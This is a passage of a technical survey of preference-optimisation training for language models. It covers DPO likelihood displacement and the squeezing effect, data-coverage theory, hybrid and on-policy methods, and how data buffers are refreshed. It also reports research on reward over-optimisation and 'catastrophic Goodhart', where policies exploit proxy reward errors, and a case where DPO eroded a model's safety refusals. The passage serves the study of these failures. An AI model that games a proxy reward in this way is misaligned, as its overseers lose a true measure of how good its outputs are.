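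Suppose each output vector has a single coordinate that measures agreement, with values of +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Preferring "No" to "Never" gives W₊ − W₋ = +1, so training moves h towards agreement. One unit of movement changes the logits of "Yes", "No" and "Never" by +1, −1 and −2. If their probabilities start at 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, they become 0.69, 0.28 and 0.03. "No" is now about eight times as likely as "Never", up from three times, but the most likely answer has changed from "No" to "Yes". Training also changes the output vectors, which favours the chosen token, so displacement occurs only where the movement of h outweighs this effect.

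For longer responses, Razin and colleagues use the theory to derive a similarity score called CHES (centred hidden embedding similarity). The score is H₊ · H₋ − ‖H₊‖², where H₊ and H₋ are the sums of the vectors h over all positions in the chosen and rejected responses. A higher score should mean a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. To test this, they ran DPO separately on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, with each group drawn from a different part of the score's range. Ranking the groups by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement, and in low-scoring groups the chosen responses became more likely. Earlier work had proposed the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other as a predictor, but it showed no such relation.

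Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues ran DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct using pairs of its own responses to unsafe prompts, with refusals labelled as better by a judge model. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For over 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals, so most pairs contrasted similar responses, like "No" and "Never". Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall. Adding an SFT term for the chosen responses also prevented it, but raised the refusal rate less than filtering did. The model generated all the original pairs just before training, so sampling from the model's own distribution does not prevent this kind of displacement.

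### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, use a squeezing effect to explain why running DPO for too long on another model's responses makes even the desired outputs less likely. The effect comes from the downward push on the rejected response.

If the logits at one position in a response are treated as free parameters, a gradient step of size η that lowers the log-probability of token k reduces that token's logit by η(1 − πₖ) and raises the logit of every other token j by ηπⱼ. The logits of the most likely tokens therefore rise most. For example, suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3, 0.099 and 0.001, and the last is the rejected one. With η = 2, a single step changes the first three to about 0.75, 0.21 and 0.05. The top token gains about 0.15, but at most 0.001 of that can come from the rejected token. Nearly all of it comes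 from the second and third tokens, which were not rejected.

Where the chosen and rejected responses share their preceding text, the upward push on the chosen token cancels this side effect. After they diverge, nothing offsets it at the rejected response's positions, and the change also affects the network's predictions on similar text, including the chosen response.

Rejecting a likely token instead raises the probability of the alternatives. If the same step pushes down the token at 0.6, the four probabilities become 0.29, 0.58, 0.13 and 0.001. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that develops this analysis, gives this as a reason for the advantage of on-policy DPO, since a policy's own samples tend to be responses it makes likely. For stored data, the thesis proposes raising the probability of the rejected responses before DPO, which made other responses lose probability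 more slowly during DPO. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces the problem to the same source in models that process images and text, namely "easy negatives", for which the loss is already small but the push on the rejected response remains too large.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats squeezing and displacement as two names for one phenomenon. But Razin and colleagues see the risk in pairs whose responses are too similar, while Ren and Sutherland see it in pairs whose rejected response the policy would almost never produce. Fresh samples reduce the second risk but may increase the first, because two samples from one policy often resemble each other.

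Removing the downward push on rejected responses altogether may also hurt generalisation. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) splits DPO's update into the parts due to chosen and rejected responses. On data unlike the training set, the rejected part at first opposed the direction in which the model eventually moved, but supported it later in training. The paper suggests that this may help DPO generalise better than SFT.

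A fall in the probability of the chosen responses is not always a sign of failure, either. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove that DPO can raise the probability of the best response even when no pair contains it, while every response in the data becomes less likely or stays the same. In their example, three responses have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the reference model gives each a probability of one third. Suppose the true reward is linear in these features and the stored pairs favour the second response over the third. Training then increases the policy's weight on the first coordinate and reduces its weight on the second. If each weight changes by 2, the probabilities become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The first response gains all the probability that the other two lose, and it is the best response because the reward is linear. The geometry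 is the same as with "Yes", "No" and "Never", but here the reward increases in the direction in which the model extrapolates.

### When stored pairs are enough

Song and colleagues also ask what the data must contain for DPO to succeed. They compare DPO with online reinforcement learning that uses a reward model fitted to the same preference pairs and collects no new judgements. The stored responses come from the reference model.

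The stronger of their two conditions is global coverage. It requires a constant C_glo such that

π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C_glo

for every policy, prompt and response. Since a policy can put all its probability on one response, the reference model must give every response a probability of at least 1/C_glo. Under this condition, DPO's score on the penalised objective J falls short of the optimum by at most the order of C_glo √ε. Here ε is the mean squared error of the rewards implied by the DPO policy, measured on samples from the reference model.

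Without global coverage, a small ε guarantees nothing. The proof uses three responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃, and the reference model produces only the first two. The optimal policy gives y₃ no probability, because any amount would make the KL divergence infinite. Suppose a DPO policy's implied rewards for y₁ and y₂ are both 0.01 too low. With β = 0.1, both probabilities are multiplied by e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.905, and the remaining 9.5% goes to y₃. The ratio of y₁'s probability to y₂'s is unchanged, so every stored pair has the same loss as under the optimal policy. But the KL divergence is infinite, so J is −∞.

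An online learner would sample y₃ in about one response in ten, and the penalty would then apply to it. More generally, the best policy under a reward model must score at least as well after the penalty as the reference model, whose penalty is zero. If the learned rewards lie between −R′ and R′, the average reward can improve by at most 2R′, so that policy's KL divergence cannot exceed 2R′/β. Song and colleagues therefore need only local coverage for online reinforcement learning, meaning that the ratio π/π_ref must stay below a constant for policies within that KL distance. The shortfall is then of the order of this smaller constant times the square root of the reward model's error.

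A language model gives every string some probability, so the infinite penalty in the counterexample does not arise. But at least one of the 10⁴⁷ ten-token strings possible with OPT's vocabulary has a reference probability of 10⁻⁴⁷ or less, so the global coverage constant C_glo is at least 10⁴⁷ and the DPO bound is useless. The local constant can also be very large. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the KL limit is 20. Song and colleagues note that the ratio can then reach exp(20/π(y | x)), which is about 2 × 10¹⁷ for a response that the policy gives half the time. They assume that the local constant is reasonably small. The theorems show that the online bound is never worse than the DPO bound, but they do not show that either is informative for an actual model.

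### HyPO: fresh samples without new labels

In the counterexample, the stored pairs contain no trace of y₃, but samples from the policy would expose it. Song and colleagues build a training method on this, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO). It repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of stored pairs and compute the DPO loss.
2. Sample responses to prompts from the dataset using the current policy. Nobody labels or scores them.
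3. Compute log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] for each sampled response. The average is an estimate of the reverse KL.
4. Update the policy to reduce the DPO loss plus λ times the reverse KL.

In the last step, the log-ratio is a fixed weight on the gradient of the response's log-probability. A sample with a log-ratio of 3 receives six times the downward weight of one with a log-ratio of 0.5. Two settings control drift: β scales the log-ratios inside the DPO loss, and λ sets the penalty on drift measured in the policy's own samples. In the derivation, λ enforces the limit of 2R′/β on the KL divergence, but R′ is unknown in practice, so the developer has to tune λ.

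Song and colleagues tested HyPO on summarising Reddit posts with two sizes of Pythia, a family of open models. The win rates are based on GPT-4's judgments, and each figure is the mean of three runs.

| Model | Method | Win rate | Reverse KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

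The fall in KL is large compared with the variation between runs, which was at most about 4. The gain in win rate is less certain for the smaller model, because both methods' win rates varied by about 2.5 points. HyPO also limited KL growth better than DPO when training continued for five passes through the data. But a KL of 49 on summaries of at most 53 tokens is nearly 1 per token, so the policy remains far from its reference. HyPO's win rate was also below PPO's in comparable experiments, and Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better than the one implicit in DPO. None of these measurements concerns the variety of the summaries.

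The general chat experiments trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, rose from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and 30.7% with HyPO. On MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations out of ten, DPO lowered the average from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. The online KL penalty seems to have prevented some decline on MT-Bench without improving the original model's score.

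### New labels in every round

HyPO uses only stored preference judgements, so it learns nothing new about what people prefer. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyse what happens when fresh responses are also labelled. In each round of their procedure, the current policy generates two responses to each of n prompts, a labeller compares them, and the next policy minimises the DPO loss on that batch alone. The reference model in the loss is always the initial policy.

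The theorem depends on a different measure of coverage. Each response has a vector of d features, and C is the smallest number such that, in every direction, the variance of the features under the target π* is at most C times their variance under the policy that supplies the data. Suppose one feature marks a good answer, which the target gives half the time and the initial policy gives once in 10,000 samples. The feature's variance is 0.25 under the target and 0.0001 under the initial policy, so C is about 2,500. If one round of training raises the answer's frequency to 10%, the variance rises to 0.09, C falls to about 2.8, and each label in the next round is far more informative.

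Kim and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle. They show that, after a round, the squared distance between the policy's parameters and the target's is at most proportional to C/n, where C is measured for the worst policy at the previous distance. A smaller distance improves coverage, which reduces the distance further in the next round. This process starts only if the first batch is large enough to overcome the poor initial coverage.

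Let R be the limit on the size of the parameters, C the worst coverage within that distance of the target, and ε the error that the developer will accept. Up to constants and some logarithmic factors, the numbers of labelled pairs are

offline: at least C/ε²

on-policy: max( R²/ε², C log(R/ε) ) in total, in batches of at least max( R²/ε², C )

In their introduction, Kim and colleagues give the on-policy total as C log(1/ε), which leaves out the R²/ε² term. That term remains because individual labels are noisy. With R = 5 and C = 10,000, the formulas give:

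| Accepted error ε | Offline pairs | On-policy pairs in total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40,000 | 23,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,000,000 | 39,000 |
| 0.01 | 100,000,000 | 250,000 |

In the last row, the R²/ε² term dominates. Beyond that point, both requirements grow at the same rate, and the on-policy learner's requirement remains smaller by a constant factor of C/R², which is 400 in this example.

These figures show how the requirements scale but don't estimate how many labels are needed in practice. The theorem's condition on the batch size contains a constant of 52e^(4βR) and further factors that depend on the number of features. With βR = 1 and d = 100, they can multiply C by more than ten million. The offline figure is a worst case over possible targets, with an initial policy that makes the important comparison hard to sample, so the requirement for a particular stored dataset may be much lower.

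The result requires four assumptions. Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. The target has the form π₀ exp(θ · φ), normalised, where π₀ is the initial policy, φ the fixed features and θ a set of weights no larger than R. The features vary in every direction under the target. Coverage worsens with distance from the target in a regular way, which is a mild condition because a cruder upper bound can replace C where the condition fails. The main comparison also sets β to about 1/R, which keeps the true rewards within a fixed range.

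Kim and colleagues' guarantee covers the whole distribution because it bounds the KL divergence between the learned policy and the target π* in both directions. The learned policy therefore cannot drop an answer to which the target gives substantial probability. But if unequal rewards and a small β make the target narrow, on-policy DPO will still converge to it.

For the same reason, their procedure does not reset the reference. If each round used the previous policy as its reference and solved its objective exactly, K rounds would produce a distribution proportional to π₀ exp(Kr/β). Ten rounds at β = 1 would have the same target as one round at β = 0.1, and further rounds would concentrate all probability on the highest-reward response.

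Stored data designed for the purpose can also produce fast convergence. In a second algorithm, half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution of prompts and responses, chosen so that the labels are informative in every feature direction. Two rounds of about dR²/ε² pairs then suffice, whatever the initial coverage. The fixed half can be prepared before training, but computing the distribution requires knowing the features and solving a separate problem for every prompt. Nobody has the features for language models in advance, so the result proves that good offline data could help but does not yet provide a way to collect them.

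### Exploration, and what stored pairs add to it

Plain on-policy sampling finds a rare good answer only by producing it by chance. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) introduces a method, XPO, that searches more deliberately. It adds the following term to the online DPO loss:

α Σ log π(ỹ | x)

The responses ỹ come from a sampling policy, such as the reference model, and α is positive. Minimising the loss therefore lowers the probability of responses that the sampling policy is likely to produce and leaves more probability for other responses.

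The link with reward comes from the formula for the optimal policy, in which β log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] equals the reward of y minus V, the best achievable value of the penalised objective on prompt x. Among policies that fit the comparisons equally well, one that gives familiar responses less probability implies a higher V, so the bonus favours the policy that implies the highest rewards for responses nobody has tried. In Song's counterexample, the DPO loss did not penalise the shift of probability to y₃. XPO uses the same freedom by design, and can do so because a labeller will judge the new responses in later rounds.

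*Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) adds stored data to this procedure. Its algorithm, HPO, has the same full name as Song's HyPO but works differently. In each round, the current policy and a sampling policy each generate a response to a prompt. A labeller compares the two responses, and HPO adds the pair to an online buffer. It then draws γ random pairs from the stored dataset and minimises the DPO loss on the buffer and these pairs, plus the exploration bonus. When γ = 0, HPO is the same as XPO.

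Since γ is fixed and the buffer grows, the influence of the stored pairs declines. With γ = 500, they make up almost all of the data in the first round, half in round 500 and a fifth in round 2,000. A large γ keeps the policy close to what the stored data support and can hinder exploration, while a small γ makes little use of existing judgements.

Bose and colleagues prove that after T rounds the shortfall in J is at most of the order of

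(V_max + R_max) e^(2R_max) √( (1 + γ/T) S / T )

leaving out logarithmic factors. R_max is the largest total reward, V_max/β limits the size of any log-ratio, and S measures how often the policy can still meet comparisons that earlier data did not prepare it for. Raising γ reduces S but increases the factor 1 + γ/T. At γ = T that factor is 2, so the stored pairs improve the bound only if they cut S by more than half.

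In a linear problem with d feature directions, the bound becomes proportional to √(d · d_hyb / T), where d_hyb is the number of directions that the stored pairs leave poorly explored. Purely online learning has a worst-case shortfall of at least order √(d²/T). If d = 100 and the stored pairs leave 25 directions poorly explored, the hybrid needs about a quarter as many new labels for the same shortfall. The stored responses need not be good, because comparing two bad answers can still reveal how a feature affects the reward. The claimed advantage over purely offline learning is less secure, because the offline worst case involves a dataset with poor coverage, which can make d_hyb as large as d.

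The comparison also leaves out the factor e^(2R_max), which is about 7 when R_max is 1 and about 22,000 when it is 5. In a simulation with 500 possible responses and 500 stored pairs, HPO came closer to the optimum than the online and offline alternatives, even when the stored pairs counted towards its total number of pairs. The rewards and policies in that simulation were linear in known features, as the theory requires, and Bose and colleagues did not test a language model.

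### Where real labels and models break the assumptions

Kim and colleagues assume that only the weights θ change during training. Training a language model also changes the vectors to which its final weights apply, so the directions that looked well covered in one round may not be the relevant ones in the next. With fixed features, the DPO loss has a single minimum, and standard methods find it efficiently. Neither is guaranteed for a neural network, and developers usually take a limited number of gradient steps on each batch. Razin and colleagues let the vectors h change but treat each one as a separate parameter, so their analysis leaves out how the network generalises from one text to another. Their score still predicted displacement in real models, so this simplification has better experimental support than fixed features do.

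The assumption that the policy class contains the optimum is also hard to check. Bose and colleagues further assume that no log-ratio exceeds V_max/β. The log-ratio of a long response is a sum over its tokens, so modest changes at each token can make V_max large. HPO's last step, choosing the best policy from all rounds, requires the true value of J, which a developer can only estimate.

The Bradley–Terry model can represent random disagreement, but it cannot represent people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because no reward is consistent with all three preferences. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* leaves such preferences to future work. Individual judges may also weigh accuracy and style differently, in which case a single reward describes none of them exactly.

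In practice, the labeller in online training is often another model, because people are too slow and expensive to compare responses in every round. Kim and colleagues assume that the labeller's judgements follow the true preferences, and point out that otherwise the policy converges to the labeller's preferences. If the labeller favours long answers, better coverage also means that the policy learns that bias more precisely.

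## Simulations: how far a model can move before true reward falls

Measuring over-optimisation requires knowing the true quality of a policy's answers at many points during training, and collecting that many human judgements is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a large "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. They trained a smaller "proxy" reward model on the gold model's preference labels and used its scores as the reward for training the policy. Over-optimisation then shows up as a rising proxy score and a falling gold score.

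### The gold-model curves

The gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. Gao and colleagues kept a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy using PPO, with no KL penalty in most runs, and separately using best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling leaves the model unchanged, draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The kept responses have a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n from the original model, or 5.9 when n is 1,000.

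With both methods, the gold score rose and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the fitted curves for the gain in gold score are

best-of-n: R = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d (a − b log d)

where a sets the early rise, b sets the decline, and the unit is one standard deviation of the gold scores. The paper shows the fitted coefficients on graphs without printing their values, so take a = 0.6 and b = 0.2 as an illustration. With reinforcement learning, the gain would be 1.17 at a KL of 10 and would peak at 1.48 at a KL of 55. It would then fall to 1.40 at 100 and 0.99 at 200, and at about 400 the policy would be no better than before training. Whatever the coefficients, this formula puts the return to zero at 7.4 times the KL of the peak.

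Gao and colleagues chose both formulas by trying several, and the one for reinforcement learning cannot hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. The best-of-n formula has better support, because they chose it using data up to n = 1,000 and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

With larger proxies, true reward peaked at a higher KL. In the reinforcement learning runs, one value of a fitted every proxy size, while b fell smoothly as the proxy grew. The peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), so a small change in b moves it a long way. In the illustration, lowering b from 0.20 to 0.18 moves the peak from a KL of 55 to 106 and raises the gain there to 1.86. More labels also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Policy size made little difference to where the peak fell, with a 6-billion-parameter policy peaking at almost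 the same KL as the smaller one.

Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL. The penalised policies followed the same gold curve but stopped earlier on it, as with early stopping. Their proxy scores were higher at the same KL, so the gap between proxy and gold scores was wider. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to other training settings, and they tested it with only one policy size and one proxy size. A penalty can still stop a policy before the gold score peaks, but the developer has to choose the penalty weight β without seeing the gold curve.

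### The same pattern in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall. They compared DPO with two related methods, IPO and SLiC. If m is β times the difference between the chosen and rejected log-ratios, the three losses are

DPO: −log σ(m)  IPO: (m − 1)²  SLiC: max(0, 1 − m)

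The DPO loss keeps falling as m grows, the SLiC loss is flat beyond m = 1, and the IPO loss rises again. The experiments used Reddit summaries, Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and seven values of β. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with human-written ones, and the win rate stood in for the gold score. Because people labelled the training pairs, a falling win rate could also reflect disagreement between GPT-4 and the labellers.

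With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. When β was small, the win rate peaked after about 25% of a single pass through the data, and further training made the summaries worse while KL kept growing. The 1-billion-parameter model's win rate fell almost immediately. The largest model's win rate fell little or not at all with IPO, which also kept KL lower than the other losses did. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but so did a quadratic in d, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

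The usual training statistics did not show where the peak was. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy at ranking pairs predicted the win rate. As in Song's example, a falling probability of the chosen responses did not always mean failure, and the win rate at first improved as that probability fell. When SFT has already fitted the reference model to those responses, their average log-ratio is roughly minus the forward KL, so it falls whenever the policy moves away from the reference.

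Rafailov and colleagues trace the decline to the freedom that stored pairs leave over responses outside the data. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously*, reduce that freedom through pessimism. Among rewards that fit the comparisons, their method favours one under which the best policy gains little over a baseline. In the DPO version, this adds the following term to the loss:

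−βη E[ log π(y | x) ], with y drawn from the baseline

where η sets the strength. If the baseline represents the stored responses, the extra term is an SFT loss on them. It has the opposite sign to XPO's exploration bonus.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Random error in the proxy does not by itself explain the fall. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus an independent error, and the true reward and the error are normally distributed with the same variance. On average, half of any gain in proxy reward is then real, so the true reward keeps rising.

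Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, identify a more extreme failure, which can occur at almost no KL. It requires heavy-tailed errors, meaning that the probability of an error larger than x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−cx). Choose a high threshold t, which the reference model's responses exceed with probability p, and raise that probability to c/t. Since the responses above the threshold score more than t, the average measured reward rises by at least about c. The cost is approximately

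KL ≈ (c/t) log[ (c/t) / p ]

Suppose p = 1/t³ and c = 10. With t = 1,000, the policy gives 1% of its probability to responses that used to appear once in a billion samples, and its measured reward rises by about 15 for a KL of 0.15. With t = 1,000,000, the gain is the same and the KL is only 0.0003. A larger c gives a larger gain, and a large enough t makes the KL as small as desired. With an exponential tail, p = e^(−t), a gain of 10 requires a KL of about 10 at either threshold.

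If the high scores come from errors, the favoured responses are no better than average. The policy otherwise behaves as before, so its true reward hardly changes. No choice of β removes the problem, because the normalising constant Z(x) contains the average of exp(r/β), which is infinite for a heavy-tailed reward, so the penalised objective has no optimum. A bounded reward, such as a right-or-wrong check, rules out this construction. Kwa and colleagues do not claim that training would find these low-KL policies, and think reward and KL would more likely grow together.

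They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One was Starling 7B-alpha, whose scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were approximately normally distributed. They also searched for high-scoring text, but found only sequences that the chat model would almost never produce. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 from the chat model, and its average reward would be less than 0.03 higher. The search covered a tiny part of the possible text, but it gave no sign that catastrophic Goodhart threatens these models.

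They prove that the penalty does work when the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward. Write the measured reward as V + X, where V is the true reward and X the error. The optimal policy reweights the reference model's responses by exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). If V and X are independent under the reference model, the second factor cancels from the distribution of V, which is then the same as if the policy had optimised the true reward alone. When both are standard normal and β = 0.5, the measured reward rises by 4 and the true reward by 2, for a KL of 4. Without the error, the same true gain would require a KL of 2, so the error doubles the KL but leaves the true gain unchanged.

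Under that condition, weakening the penalty always raises true reward. Gao's gold scores peaked, so at least one part of the condition must have failed there. Kwa and colleagues suspect that independence failed, because responses that the proxy overrates may also have features that people dislike. It is not enough for errors to average zero at every level of quality, because if mediocre answers have large errors and good answers have none, the highest proxy scores go almost entirely to mediocre answers.

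### More labels and refreshed reward models

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the number of labels affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a model in which the rewards of different responses are independent and normal with standard deviation s. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the gain in true reward is at most

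s √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2qM) } )

where q is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of many normal draws improves very slowly as their number grows. With s = 1 and q = 0.01, the limit is 2.3 for 600 comparisons and 4.2 for 300,000. Doubling the labels raises the useful KL budget by at most 0.69. Beyond that budget the bound is flat, so it explains why gains stop but not why gold scores fall.

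The experiment used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Statistical tests could not distinguish √(log M) from log M at that size, though they favoured √(log M) for the larger proxies with noiseless labels. The evidence that peak gold reward grows slowly with M is therefore stronger than the evidence for the square root. The number of training prompts also rose with M, from 2 to 1,000, so some of the gain may come from more varied prompts.

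Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n sampling up to n = 8,192, a KL of about 8, and reweighted samples from the reference model to approximate the penalised optimum. They did not train a policy, and training might stop at a different point even with the same proxy.

A developer can also collect labels on the current policy's responses and train a new proxy. Gao and colleagues predict the benefit by assuming that a and b stay the same for each new proxy and that the distances d add up over rounds. Using k proxies in turn then adds b d log k to the final gold score. With b = 0.2 and d = 10, a second proxy adds 1.39 and a fourth adds 0.58. They expect the formula to fail when k is large.

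*Scaling Laws* did not test this prediction, but *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated the procedure with a gold model. Over-optimisation shrank each round as the proxies came closer to the gold model, but never disappeared, and improvement began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the base policy was the most robust option, though it left less room for optimisation.

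### Simulated judges, KL and harm

A gold model can be wrong. One prompt in Gao's data is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten responses, the one the proxy scored highest was the correct answer, "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Out of 30,000, the one it scored highest was about potholes letting in water, yet its gold score was 0.55. A rise in gold score can therefore come partly from exploiting the gold model's errors, which the simulation would count as real improvement.

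Gao's gold and proxy models also share the GPT-3 architecture and may make similar mistakes, which would make the proxy look safer than it is. Aouad and colleagues tested noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the gold model's ranking, and the slow growth persisted. But people can also make consistent errors, such as preferring answers that only look correct. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation leaves out the gap between what labellers choose and what people want. The KL at which a simulated score peaks is therefore not a safe limit for training on human judgements.

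A KL limit found with one method is also a poor guide to the limit for another, because reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold score. KL also doesn't distinguish harmless changes from dangerous ones. Suppose one policy starts every answer with a greeting that the reference model used once in 1,000 answers, and otherwise behaves as before. Its KL from the reference model is 6.9. Another policy gives a dangerous answer 1% of the time, where the reference model did so once in a million. Its KL is 0.08, so the penalty for the greeting is more than 80 times larger.

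## Experiments: refreshing preference data with new samples

Stored preference pairs go out of date as the policy changes. Developers can renew them with a loop of six steps:

1. A copy of the policy samples several responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. A scorer rates them. It may be a reward model, another language model or an automatic check.
3. A pairing rule selects chosen and rejected responses and drops any prompt on which the scores do not differ.
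4. The new pairs replace the stored ones or join them in a buffer.
5. The policy trains on the pairs for a set number of updates, usually with the DPO loss.
6. The trainer copies the updated policy into the generating model, and sometimes into the reference model too, and the loop begins again.

Iterative DPO repeats the loop a few times, making a full pass over a set of prompts in each round. Semi-online DPO copies the policy into the generating model much more often, after every s updates.

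### Forming the pairs

On mathematics problems, Lanchantin and colleagues pair a random correct response with a random incorrect one. On chat prompts, where a reward model scores each response, they pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest. They also tried pairing every correct response with every incorrect one and averaging the losses, which made no substantial difference.

Training on a pair of equally good responses would teach an arbitrary preference, so tied pairs must be removed. *OffSeeker* (2026), a paper on agents that carry out research tasks, pairs the two best responses with the two worst and keeps a pair only if the chosen response has the strictly higher score. If seven of eight responses score 1 and the last scores 0, two of the four pairs survive. With a right-or-wrong reward, ties become common as the policy improves. A policy that solves a problem 90% of the time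 gets all eight samples right 43% of the time. In one run by Lanchantin and colleagues, roughly half of the mathematics prompts were dropped from each batch.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, tested whether the quality of the chosen or the rejected response matters more. They collected five responses to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different pairings. On UltraFeedback prompts, with the worst response always rejected, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 25.8% to 36.5% as the chosen response improved from second-worst to best. With the best response always chosen, changing the rejected response from second-best to worst raised the win rate only from 33.6% to 36.5%. In two other comparisons with identical chosen responses, a wider quality gap added 0.8 and 1.4 points. Sampling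 more responses per prompt therefore helps mainly by providing a better chosen response.

It is tempting, then, to keep a set of excellent stored responses as the chosen side and refresh only the rejected side. Pan and colleagues prove that this comes close to SFT. When β is small, the DPO loss pushes chosen responses up and rejected responses down with nearly equal weight. If the rejected responses come from the policy itself, the downward pushes cancel on average, because the average of ∇ log π(y | x) over the policy's own samples is the gradient of the total probability, which is always one. Up to smaller terms, the policy minimises

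(β/2) × [ SFT loss on the chosen responses + (β/2) KL(π ‖ π_ref) ]

The fresh rejected samples contribute only a weak reverse KL penalty, with a weight of 0.05 relative to the SFT loss when β = 0.1. Refreshing the rejected samples alone added little in the UltraFeedback test, where this form of online DPO reached a win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for SFT on the same chosen responses and 36.5% for DPO on stored pairs of best and worst responses.

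### What stays in the buffer

Lanchantin and colleagues keep no old pairs. *CoRe* (2026) builds one set of pairs in each phase and reuses it for an epoch, on a production system that rewrites video search queries. The system retrains every week, and scoring a whole phase at once lets it do the scoring at off-peak hours, when it does not compete with live searches. Chen and colleagues add to the stored data, combining new pairs with half of a public preference dataset in each of three rounds.

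In *SVSR*, Qian, Su and colleagues (2026) train a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, using a size-limited buffer of preference pairs. The buffer starts with pairs built from the SFT data. At intervals, the current policy generates new candidates, a stronger teacher model judges them, and a filter discards ambiguous pairs. To make room, they remove either the oldest pairs first or those that contribute little to the loss or have a small difference in score. The reference remains the SFT model throughout. The average score on six benchmarks rose from 59.8 to 62.5 in this stage, but the main results include no run on the stored pairs alone, so the gain may not come from the refresh.

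*PrefPI* (2026) stores 40 preferred and 50 rejected episodes in separate first-in-first-out buffers. Iterative DPO was unstable and became much steadier with these buffers, but the same set of changes included an updated reference, so the buffers alone may not explain the improvement. The policy is a diffusion model that generates trajectories, so the result may not carry over to text.

The size of a buffer determines how old its pairs can get. If it holds 20,000 pairs, each round adds 2,000, and a round lasts 100 updates, the oldest pairs come from a policy about 1,000 updates back, however recent the generating model is. Old pairs can also help preserve an answer that the policy has nearly dropped. If 29 has fallen to 1% of the answers to the prime-number prompt, eight fresh samples include it only 8% of the time, so pairs in which 29 is the preferred answer will mostly have to come from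 stored data.

Labels can also become inconsistent. If people judged the stored pairs and a model judges the new ones, the two sets of labels may reflect different preferences. Rescoring the old responses with the current judge removes the inconsistency but discards the original judgements. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, relabelled all their stored pairs this way to compare stored and fresh responses fairly.

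### One prompt through two rounds

Take the prime-number prompt and a buffer with one stored pair, which prefers 23 to 27. Suppose the policy's answers have these probabilities:

| | 23 | 29 | 27 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before round 1 | 50% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| After round 1 | 70% | 10% | 5% | 15% |

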